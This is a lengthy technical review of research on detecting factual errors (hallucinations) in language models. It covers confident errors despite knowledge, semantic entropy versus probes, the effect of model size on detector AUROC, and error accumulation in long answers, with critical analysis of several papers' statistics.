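To find errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, researchers took questions it had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with a new opening. Some openings asked for help with a school project, some told the model to be accurate, and one described a weaker student who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model and the opening, the models got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the opening may not explain every change.

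Simhi and colleagues tested whether errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge differ from errors it makes without it. They shifted the models' activations in the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. This adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, the shift corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those made without it. The two groups appear to differ, though most errors in both remained uncorrected.

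Between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the certainty score. These percentages exclude questions that the model never answered correctly, so they are not shares of all errors. Confident errors make up a smaller share of known questions. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, about 9% of known answers became wrong and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors affected roughly 4% of known questions. The same calculation gives about 1% on TriviaQA.

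"High certainty" here means certainty above the cut-off that best separates wrong answers from correct ones. If the certainty scores of wrong and correct answers overlap, some wrong answers will land above any cut-off, so these errors could just be noise. To test this, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors they found under different prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, 13% to 27% of the confident errors found under either of two prompts appeared under both, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. Noise alone cannot explain that overlap, but most confident errors appeared under only one of the two prompts.

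They also tested whether various methods would make a model abstain when it would otherwise give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. Methods based on certainty worked well on these errors overall but much worse on the confident ones, as expected, since the confident errors were selected using certainty scores. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. A probe lost only a little accuracy on the confident errors, and raising their share of its training data to 65% made it 1% to 5% better than the existing methods.

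### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Simhi and colleagues used a single prompt to decide what a model knows, while Kim and colleagues used many. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and reworded each question 30 ways without adding hints. They combined the rewordings with several instructions and five decoding settings, then sorted the questions each model had got wrong under the original prompt.

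- A recoverable error becomes a correct answer under at least one of the conditions. Kim and colleagues call it a semantic illusion.
- A persistent error stays wrong under every condition, and the model never expresses doubt. This is what they call a confabulation.
- A question falls under expressed doubt if the model never answers it correctly but admits uncertainty under at least one condition.

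They sorted the errors twice. The first time, all the instructions only asked for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The shares below are for ten rewordings, and the miss rates are averages over the seven detectors that use uncertainty.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
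| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

More than 60% of the errors were recoverable, which suggests that many of the questions Simhi and colleagues classified as unknown might also be answered correctly if reworded. But one correct answer among many attempts may be luck. The median recoverable question got a correct answer on only 17% of the rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A model that guessed correctly 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues accept that extra conditions can turn persistent errors into recoverable ones but not the reverse.

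Persistent errors are not necessarily confident errors, because the definition also covers a model that gives a different wrong name each time. This may be why, without an invitation to say "I don't know", detectors missed persistent errors no more often than recoverable ones. The 4% that remain after the invitation are closer to confident errors, because the model asserted an answer even when it could have declined. Detectors missed half of these on average, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across the seven detectors. Miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

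Kim and colleagues consider it a failure when a detector flags a question in the expressed-doubt column, because they do not count admitted uncertainty as hallucination. That seems too harsh for most of these questions. The detectors saw only the original prompt, while the label depends on all the conditions. Most questions that moved into this column after the invitation had been persistent errors before it, so the model had answered the original prompt wrongly and without expressing doubt. A user would want a warning about such an answer.

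Detectors that use stated uncertainty were best at finding expressed doubt and worst at finding persistent errors. Those that read activations were the best uncertainty-based detectors of persistent errors, and they caught these more often than recoverable ones. This agrees with the probe results from Tan and colleagues, but the groups of detectors are small and overlap, since only two methods use stated uncertainty and one of them also reads activations.

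Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

### Answers with zero entropy

To show how confident errors affect selective answering, Phillips and colleagues plotted semantic entropy against a probe's score for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA. Many answers, some correct and some wrong, had an entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

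| Model, on TriviaQA | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of semantic entropy | Lead of the probe | Rank correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | +0.044 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | −0.071 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | −0.073 | 0.50 |

The probe beat semantic entropy only for Qwen, and that lead could be due to chance because there were about 150 test answers. The moderate correlations between the two scores matter more, because they suggest that each score contains information the other lacks.

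A hypothetical example shows why that information is needed. Of 100 answers, 60 have zero entropy, 20 have medium entropy and 20 have high entropy.

| Answers given | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero entropy only | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Zero and medium entropy | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| All | 100 | 33 | 33% |

The 60 answers at zero entropy are tied, so a threshold has to accept all of them or none. Accepting only these gives an error rate of 15%, and raising the threshold adds answers that, as is usual, are wrong more often. No threshold can therefore bring the error rate below 15% unless the system declines every question. The AUROC in this example is 0.78, which is ordinary for semantic entropy and doesn't show that a 10% target is out of reach. Phillips and colleagues saw the same problem with Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate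 down to 15% unless the system declined nearly every question.

A probe can rank the answers that tie at zero entropy. Suppose that the 20 it rates as riskiest, out of 60, include six of the nine errors. If the system withholds those 20, it answers the other 40 questions with three errors, a rate of 7.5%, but it also withholds 14 correct answers. The probe does not have to be very good for this. If it only sorted the 60 answers into these two groups, its AUROC among them would be about 0.70.

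Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, the combination had a higher AUROC and AUPRC than entropy alone on all three question sets. Error rates also generally came closer to their targets, but combining the probe with semantic entropy did not reliably improve them on MedicalQA. They suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model gets most answers wrong. They trained the combination on the same answers as the probe, and acknowledge that this makes the results slightly optimistic.

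### The cost of using a probe

Many commercial services do not provide the activations that a probe reads. As a partial workaround, Tan and colleagues fed Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions into a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen itself. Combining the two probes gave 0.879. Probes on second models with only 3B parameters reached 0.813 by themselves. Models this small could probably not answer most of the questions that Qwen got wrong, so part of the signal may come from the kind of question, as in the question-only tests by Seo and colleagues.

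With or without a second model, someone has to mark the training answers. Phillips and colleagues used roughly 700 for each model and question set. If 9% of answers are confident errors, as in the invented example, 700 answers contain only about 63, and collecting 500 would take more than 5,500 marked answers. Question sets come with reference answers that make marking cheap, but a company whose users ask about its own products would have to pay people who know the subject to do the marking.

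Probes also transfer less well to new questions when detecting confident errors than when detecting other errors. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training a probe on the other question set lowered its average AUROC by 0.06 on self-consistent errors and by 0.02 on other errors.

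## Comparing models of different sizes

Instead of training a probe, a user could switch to a larger model. Whether this helps depends on how often the larger model is wrong, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how easily a detector can separate its remaining errors from its correct answers. These three properties can change independently, though papers sometimes treat them as one question.

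Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, because right and wrong answers get the same value. If the model had the same accuracy but gave its correct answers a confidence of 99% and its wrong answers 95%, the AUROC would be 1, even though its confidence in the wrong answers would be far too high.

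### Error rates

Larger models usually make fewer errors on the same questions. The most controlled evidence comes from *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024). The researchers trained models from scratch so that they would know every fact the models had seen. Each training example was a triplet of subject, relationship and object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. To test a model, they gave it a subject and relationship and let it complete the object. They counted the completion as a hallucination if the resulting triplet was not in the training data. This is close to closed-book question answering, without the ambiguity of ordinary language.

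The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters. On the same training data, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models trained for longer. The largest and longest-trained model was still wrong on about 5% of the facts it had seen when sampling at temperature 1, and on about 1.5% when it always chose the most probable token. Reaching a 5% error rate required a model about ten times larger than was then considered optimal for that amount of data, and at least 20 passes through the data. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

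Giving a model of fixed size more facts to learn made it hallucinate more. We can therefore infer little about a model's error rate from its parameter count unless we also know how many facts it had to learn and how often each one appeared in its training data.

Small differences in size may not matter much. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. On NQ-Open, the error rate fell from 65% at 3.8B to 58% at 7B and 54% at 13B. On HotpotQA, it fell from 69% to 60%, then rose to 64%. On WebQA, a set of factual questions based on the Freebase database, it stayed between 46% and 50%.

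### Confidence and later training

Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True) in 2022, also studied whether models can predict their own success on multiple-choice questions. Hron and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the models were well calibrated on most questions, except for those involving rare facts or unfamiliar kinds of data. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

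Later training also affects calibration, possibly more than size does. Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities after instruction training, although the number of parameters was the same. Such a shift may not change how well a detector ranks answers, but anyone who replaces a base model with its instruction-trained version needs to reset the detector's threshold.

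Later training can also change the ranking. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a version that Google adapted for medicine. The detector was a classifier that used only two to nine of the model's neurons. Its AUROC was 0.811 for Gemma and 0.735 for MedGemma on TriviaQA, 0.974 and 0.955 on BioASQ, and 0.628 and 0.612 on NQ-Open. The detector therefore did worse on MedGemma even on BioASQ, which consists of life-sciences questions. Parameter count cannot explain the TriviaQA gap, because the two models are the same size, but different error rates or answer styles may explain part of it.

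### Semantic entropy in older models

Early evidence suggested that hallucination detection works better on larger models. Kuhn and colleagues tested four OPT models, from 2.7B to 30B parameters, on about 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose steadily with model size, and its lead over other scores widened.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, tested the same four models. They corrected the entropy formula from the 2023 paper and proposed a new sampling method, which replaces a word whose replacement is likely to change the answer's meaning and then lets the model complete the rest. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

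| Uncertainty score | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-averaged plain entropy | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Plain entropy | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.812 |
| Semantic entropy, 2023 formula | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected formula | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| Semantic entropy, new sampling method | 0.809 | 0.829 | 0.845 | 0.840 |

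Every score improved by 0.03 to 0.04 between 2.7B and 13B, which is too much to be chance with this many questions. None improved between 13B and 30B. The small drop could be chance, but the results do not support a steady rise up to 30B. Semantic entropy's lead over length-averaged plain entropy also barely widened. With the 2023 formula, the lead was 0.012 at 2.7B and 0.018 at 30B.

On TruthfulQA, the scores showed no trend with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the corrected formula scored 0.846, 0.781, 0.896 and 0.864, while the 2023 formula stayed between 0.405 and 0.512. All these figures are doubtful because of how the answers were marked. Aichberger and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its word overlap with the closest true reference exceeded its overlap with the closest false one by 0.5. Few answers are likely to pass, because true and false references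 for the same question often share many words.

Farquhar and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on how well semantic entropy works as a detector. For models from 7B to 70B in three families, its AUROC, averaged over five question sets, stayed between 0.78 and 0.81. An average like this can hide opposite changes, such as a rise on hard questions and a fall on easy ones.

P(True), by contrast, seemed to improve with size, and they suggest that it may become more competitive for very capable models. This is plausible because P(True) relies on a model recognising wrong answers, which should be easier for a model that knows more. But parameter count is only a rough guide to that ability. P(True) did much worse than semantic entropy with OPT 30B, whereas Tong and colleagues found that it outperformed the usual form of semantic entropy with Llama3-8B, a smaller but much newer model.

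### Newer comparisons within one family

Models from one family differ in fewer ways besides size, although developers may still train the larger ones differently. The next table combines results from *Grad Detect* (2026), *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026) with the multiple-choice tests by Sychev and colleagues.

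| Source | Models | Questions | Detector | AUROC, smallest | AUROC, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grad Detect* | Several families, 1B to 7–12B | Several sets | Gradients | 0.78–0.82 | 0.83–0.86 |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | TriviaQA | Probe that estimates semantic entropy | 0.783 | 0.762 |
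| *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | CSQA | Perplexity | 0.546 | 0.587 |
| *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | CSQA | fDBD, a method adapted from detecting unfamiliar inputs | 0.589 | 0.669 |
| Sychev and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5B and 72B | MMLU-Pro, complex reasoning | Entropy over the options | 0.68 | 0.76 |
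| *HalluScan* | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | Several domains | Average of all detectors | 0.582 | 0.503 |

Most of these rows show a modest improvement with size. The evidence for closed-book questions is weaker than it appears from the table, because CSQA tests common sense and MMLU-Pro gives the model a list of options. The first row is more relevant because it includes TriviaQA. Its detector compares an answer's gradients, which show how training on that answer would change the model's parameters, with typical gradients for correct and wrong answers. The detector's AUROC rose with each increase in model size in every family.

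The last row is weak evidence of a decline. It averages over all methods, including one whose mean AUROC was only 0.454, so a few bad detectors could have pulled the average down for reasons unrelated to size.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC rose by 0.030 from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 8B, but the AUROCs of the other four detectors fell by 0.021 to 0.049. Each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so most of the individual changes could be chance. The results don't support the idea that larger models are generally easier or harder for detectors. Semantic entropy scored 0.851 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.035 higher than on Qwen3 8B, so changing the model family affected its score at least as much as doubling the number of parameters.

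The Phi-3 comparison by Gupta and colleagues appears to show no effect of size. Their detector picks out the key facts in an answer, writes a question about each, and asks the model these questions. It flags a fact if the new answer disagrees with it or if the probabilities of the leading tokens are nearly even. They conclude that detection is similar across sizes, but they measured it with AUPRC, whose chance level is the error rate:

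| Model | NQ-Open: AUPRC (chance) | HotpotQA: AUPRC (chance) | WebQA: AUPRC (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8B | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
| 7B | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| 13B | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

On NQ-Open, the detector's AUPRC was only 0.04 above chance for the smallest model, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the two larger ones. This is 11% of the possible improvement over chance for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. HotpotQA shows a similar improvement from 3.8B to 7B, and WebQA shows almost none. These adjustments are rough, and AUROCs would have made the comparison easier. But detection probably improves somewhat with model size, even though the AUPRCs are nearly constant.

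### The evidence that larger models are harder to check

Hron and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their triplet experiment, partly because of the same measure. To build a detector, they further trained a copy of the model under test to judge whether a completion was wrong. For training data, they sampled five completions at temperature 1 for every pair of subject and relationship. Some detectors read the whole triplet, and others judged each token of the object as the model produced it.

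Detector accuracy rose with the size of the model under test, but the researchers rightly gave this little weight, because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate if the model hallucinates 5% of the time. They used AUPRC instead. It was lowest for the largest models, so they concluded that errors become harder to detect as models grow.

They justify the choice by stating that AUPRC does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations. This is incorrect and conflicts with their discussion of limitations, where they acknowledge that the varying error rates strongly affected the detectors. Precision falls as errors become rarer, so AUPRC would have fallen even if the quality of the detectors had stayed constant.

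The precision-recall curves in the paper still contain useful information. If the error rate is e and a curve shows precision p at recall R, the share of correct answers that the detector flags is

false alarm rate = R × e(1 − p) / (p(1 − e))

Errors that the detector flags make up a share eR of all the model's answers. If the detector's precision is p, correct answers that it flags make up a further share, eR(1 − p)/p. Dividing this second share by the share of answers that are correct, 1 − e, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

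Suppose a larger model has an error rate of 5%, and the detector's precision-recall curve shows 30% precision at 80% recall. The false alarm rate is then about 10%. If the same detector design had a false alarm rate of 5% for a smaller model at that recall, the larger model's errors would be harder to separate from its correct answers. If the false alarm rate were instead 5% for both models, the larger model's lower precision would come entirely from its lower error rate. Repeating this calculation along the whole curve would give an AUROC.

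Even without any conversion, the curves also show that catching a given share of the larger models' errors requires checking more correct answers for each error found. This extra work matters in practice, whether the errors are harder to recognise or just rarer.

There are two further reasons to interpret the trend cautiously. First, the detector was a copy of the model under test, so both increased in size together. Larger detectors did better on the same set of answers, which should have favoured the larger models, so a fall in AUROC despite this would be more striking. Second, the errors were unusual. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed roughly 70% of the largest model's hallucinations, so most of its errors at temperature 1 were probably unlucky samples rather than its most likely answers. A deployed system that uses a low temperature would make different errors.

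Hron and colleagues acknowledge that their models were much smaller than leading models and were trained on data without repeated facts. Their results show that a detector's measured performance can fall as a model makes fewer errors, but not how detectable a 70B model's errors are.

### How the mix of errors changes

AUROC can genuinely decline if a larger model mainly corrects the errors that were easy to detect. Suppose a small and a large model answer the same 100 questions, and a detector either flags each answer or does not.

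| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 12 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 4 |
| Correct answers flagged | 10 of 60 | 5 of 88 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 10 | 8 |
| Correct answers not flagged | 50 | 83 |
| Error rate among answers not flagged | 17% | 9% |

The large model makes 26 fewer errors that the detector catches than the small model does, but only two fewer that it misses. Its AUROC is lower because the detector misses two thirds of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's. Yet a user who sees only the unflagged answers gets fewer wrong answers and many more correct ones from the large model, so choosing the small model for its higher AUROC would be a mistake.

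Tan and colleagues found that larger models made errors that varied between samples much less often than smaller models did, but made self-consistent errors about as often or more often.

More knowledge can also raise AUROC, because a small model's correct answers include many lucky guesses. Suppose a small model knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the other 60, getting a fifth of its guesses right. A detector that identifies guesses perfectly but cannot tell lucky ones from wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.88. If a large model knows 80 answers and guesses 20 with the same luck, the AUROC is 0.98, because nearly all of its correct answers have low uncertainty scores.

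These two effects could explain some of the conflicting results. As model size increases, detection may improve while accuracy rises from low to moderate, then decline as errors that repeat across samples make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Testing this hypothesis would require separate AUROCs for repeated and non-repeated errors at each model size, on the same questions.

### What else changes with size

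Comparisons that include larger models often vary other factors as well as size. In May 2026, Fujikawa and Sato published results for 8B, 12B and 70B models on four question sets. Their detector extracts features from the model's activations at every token and keeps the highest value of each feature. The table gives the detector's AUROC, with the error rate in brackets.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
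|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.924 (23%) | 0.936 (18%) | 0.937 (8%) |
| SQuAD | 0.827 (66%) | 0.871 (57%) | 0.880 (44%) |
| Natural Questions | 0.815 (63%) | 0.867 (50%) | 0.897 (32%) |
| BioASQ | 0.899 (48%) | 0.913 (39%) | 0.884 (30%) |
| Later training | None (base model) | Instruction training | Instruction training |
| Stored in 4-bit format | No | No | Yes |
| Average TriviaQA answer | 8.7 tokens | 5.5 tokens | 24.5 tokens |

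The apparent benefit of size in the first three rows may have other causes, because no two of the models differ only in size. The 12B model comes from a different developer than the two Llama models. The larger Llama model is a later version than the smaller one, and it also had instruction training and ran in a compressed format. The models also answered the same prompt at very different lengths, so on TriviaQA the detector processed about three times as many tokens for the 70B model as for the 8B one.

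The trend also depends on the detector. Fujikawa and Sato tested a second method, which weights the activations by how many sampled answers share the same meaning. Its average AUROC over the four sets was 0.877 at 8B, 0.889 at 12B and 0.885 at 70B. On BioASQ, its AUROC fell as model size increased, from 0.903 to 0.894 to 0.880.

When a model makes fewer errors, its detector has fewer to learn from. On TriviaQA, the training data contained 996 wrong answers from the 8B model but only 343 from the 70B model. The judge's mistakes also matter more. It marked 406 of the 70B model's 5,362 test answers wrong. If it had wrongly rejected 2% of the correct answers, about a quarter of those 406 would actually have been correct.

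A cleaner comparison would use several sizes from one model family, all with the same kind of post-training, numerical precision and prompt. Running one model in both full and 4-bit precision would show how much compression affects the results. Neither Fujikawa and Sato nor Mittal and Mittal, who also used 4-bit models, made that comparison.

### Commercial models

OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, but both sell a smaller, cheaper version alongside the main model, so the results from Chauhan and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had AUROCs 0.016 to 0.062 lower than their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both token probabilities and repeated samples. On SimpleQA, the main models had AUROCs 0.029 to 0.062 higher in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Gemini with token probabilities,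 where Pro was 0.069 lower than Flash.

This pattern would fit the hypothesis about the mix of errors if HotpotQA is the easier set for these models. Better models may avoid most variable errors there but still make many on SimpleQA. However, with 1,000 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance, and Google and OpenAI may have trained the smaller versions differently from the larger ones.

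Newer commercial models still make many factual errors when they answer without documents. In *Beyond Questions*, about a third of GPT-5.4's statements were wrong, but this error rate doesn't show how well a detector would find the errors. The size comparisons described here cover models up to about 70B parameters and commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They include no AUROC for the leading models of 2026.

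A test of those models would also need to report how often they decline to answer. Suppose the large model in the earlier example declined all nine questions on which the detector flagged its answer. It would then give 91 answers with eight errors, an error rate of 9%. The detector would flag none of them, so its AUROC would be 0.50. The model would have become more reliable by filtering out the flagged answers itself, but the AUROC alone would make this look like a failure.

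## Carrying results over to long answers and step-by-step reasoning

People ask language models for biographies and explanations as well as short facts. These longer answers contain many claims, which affects every step of a detector test.

Long answers are harder to mark because they have no single reference answer. Someone has to split the text into claims and look for evidence about each one. Marking the whole answer right or wrong takes less work, but the result may be uninformative. If each of ten claims has an independent 10% chance of being false, 65% of answers contain at least one false claim. If the chance is 30%, 97% of answers do, and the detector has almost no correct answers to separate from the wrong ones.

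Sampling is also harder to interpret for long answers. Two short answers to the same question usually differ because the model is uncertain, but two biographies of the same person may differ because one covers childhood and the other career. The claims in a long answer also depend on each other. Once a model has written that someone was a chemist, it is likely to go on to mention chemistry prizes, whether or not the person was a chemist.

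### Turning biographies back into short questions

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then turned each claim into short questions. They had considered regenerating each sentence and measuring how much its meaning varied, but rejected this because the new sentences often covered a different subject, such as family instead of profession.

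1. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers agreed with every split, and marked 45 of the claims false by hand.
2. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might have answered. The prompt asked for varied questions with short answers and ruled out yes-or-no questions.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt included the biography up to that point.
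4. A program grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and computed discrete semantic entropy. The claim's score was the average over its six questions.

Each question can produce only five entropy values. The entropy is 0 if all four items agree, 0.56 if one differs from the other three, 0.69 for two pairs, 1.04 for one pair and two single items, and 1.39 if all four differ. Because the original claim is one of the four items, the score applies to that claim and not just to the question. If the three new answers agree but contradict the claim, the entropy is 0.56, compared with 0 in the short-answer version.

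GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the models in the short-answer tests rarely did. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum, so that repeated refusals would not look like certainty.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two other methods, an adapted P(True) and a direct question about whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims. However, the test had only 45 false and 105 true claims, so an AUROC of around 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05 if the claims were independent. Claims about the same person are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

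The procedure keeps the most useful features of the closed-book test: short answers, one fact per answer, and no documents for the model to consult. But a program has to infer each question from an uncertain claim, whereas a person writing a trivia question starts from a known fact. Farquhar and colleagues name this step as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss obvious parts of a claim.

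Averaging weakens the signal from a wrong detail that few questions cover. Suppose a claim gives the right university but the wrong year, and only one of the six questions is about the year. If that question scores 1.39 and the others score 0, the claim's average is 0.23. A true claim with minor variation in the answers to three questions, each scoring 0.56, would average 0.28 and look more doubtful than the false one.

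Keeping the earlier text in the prompt makes clear which person and period a question is about, but it also repeats any false statement the model has already made. If the biography wrongly calls someone a chemist, all three answers about their prizes may be consistent with that mistake. Asking the same questions without the biography would show how much of the agreement comes from that text.

The method also requires a lot of computation. It needed 2,700 short answers for 150 claims, or about 129 per biography, and the biographies averaged only 442 characters. Because the short-answer tests used other models, the two experiments do not show how much harder detection becomes when the same model writes at length.

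### Error rates within a long answer

In the July 2026 preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti studied how errors build up within an answer, using 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families. A Claude model split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. No person checked Claude's labels, so the error rates include its mistakes.

In Chakrabarti's results on biographies from the FActScore benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 8.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 65.1% for Qwen3 32B, so larger models were more reliable in the usual sense. His conclusion that "bigger language models are less reliable" refers to the relative rise in the error rate between the start and end of an answer, which he estimated with a logistic regression. The next table gives the error rate at the start, its relative rise, and the implied error rate at the end for FActScore and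 for LongFact++, a set of prompts on many subjects.

| Qwen3 model | Biographies: start | End | Relative rise | LongFact++: start | End | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97% | 99% | 2% | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| 1.7B | 90% | 95% | 6% | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| 4B | 67% | 92% | 39% | 27% | 49% | 87% |
| 8B | 42% | 69% | 63% | 21% | 42% | 97% |
| 14B | 16% | 36% | 127% | 19% | 34% | 82% |
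| 32B | 14% | 45% | 230% | 11% | 28% | 153% |

On biographies, the largest model's error rate more than triples but still ends at less than half the smallest model's starting rate. The smallest model's rate could not have risen much, because a rate of 97% can grow by at most 3% of its value, while a rate of 14% can grow sevenfold. The relative rise therefore tends to be larger for better models even if nothing else about their behaviour changes.

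Other ways of measuring the change show a weaker trend. On LongFact++, the error rate rises by 23 percentage points for the 4B model and 17 for the 32B model. The regression also estimates how much the odds of an error grow, a measure with no such ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 at 0.6B, 2.7 at 4B and 3.1 at 32B, so most of the increase with size occurs between 0.6B and 4B. In the OLMo-3 family, the relative rise on biographies is smaller for the larger model than for the 7B model.

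The finding that errors become more common later in an answer seems well supported, since the effect was statistically significant in 20 of 22 model-benchmark pairings on biographies and LongFact++. The cause is less clear. A model may build on its own mistakes, or it may state the best-known facts first and obscure ones later.

### Errors that follow other errors

To test whether errors lead to more errors, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one. He used only LongFact++ answers containing both kinds, which excludes subjects the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong.

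| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with size, but the difference is almost constant from 1.7B upwards, and larger models make fewer errors in both columns. The rising ratio therefore may not show that larger models compound their mistakes more, as Chakrabarti argues. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same part of a subject. If a model has learned about a politician's time in office but not her childhood, false claims about her childhood will appear together even if none of them causes another.

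He also tried to prevent a second false claim from following the first. While a smaller model wrote the text between the two claims, a program used a larger model's probabilities to adjust its choice of tokens. With this adjustment, between 21% and 60% of the second false claims did not recur. However, he had selected these cases because the second claim was originally false. Some would have become true if the model had simply written them again, since the 8B model followed a false claim with a true one half the time. He did not test rewriting without the adjustment, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction was due to chance.

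A related experiment adjusted tokens wherever the larger model strongly preferred a token that the smaller model underrated. The best setting reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Settings meant to have the opposite effect did not generally reduce errors in the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for those models. But Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after the experiment, and four of the six models had only about 20 answers each. The method also needs a better model running alongside, so he presents the result as an upper limit rather than a practical remedy.

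### Semantic entropy on a run of false claims

If a model treats its earlier mistakes as settled, a detector could score its later mistakes as more certain. Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for false claims made by the four smallest Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. For the 8B model, for example, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also far more later errors (10,900) than first errors (2,858).

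These figures do not show that semantic entropy is worse at detecting later errors, because the comparison includes no true claims. Suppose semantic entropy averages 0.25 for first errors and 0.15 for true claims at the same point. If both averages fall by 0.09 later in the answer and the spread of scores stays the same, the AUROC does not change. If only the average for false claims falls, to 0.16, the detector becomes almost useless. Chakrabarti's results are compatible with both cases.

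His scoring method creates another problem. He compared each claim with 25 complete answers to the original prompt instead of turning it into questions. DeBERTa, the entailment model, judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral, and the score was the entropy over these three outcomes.

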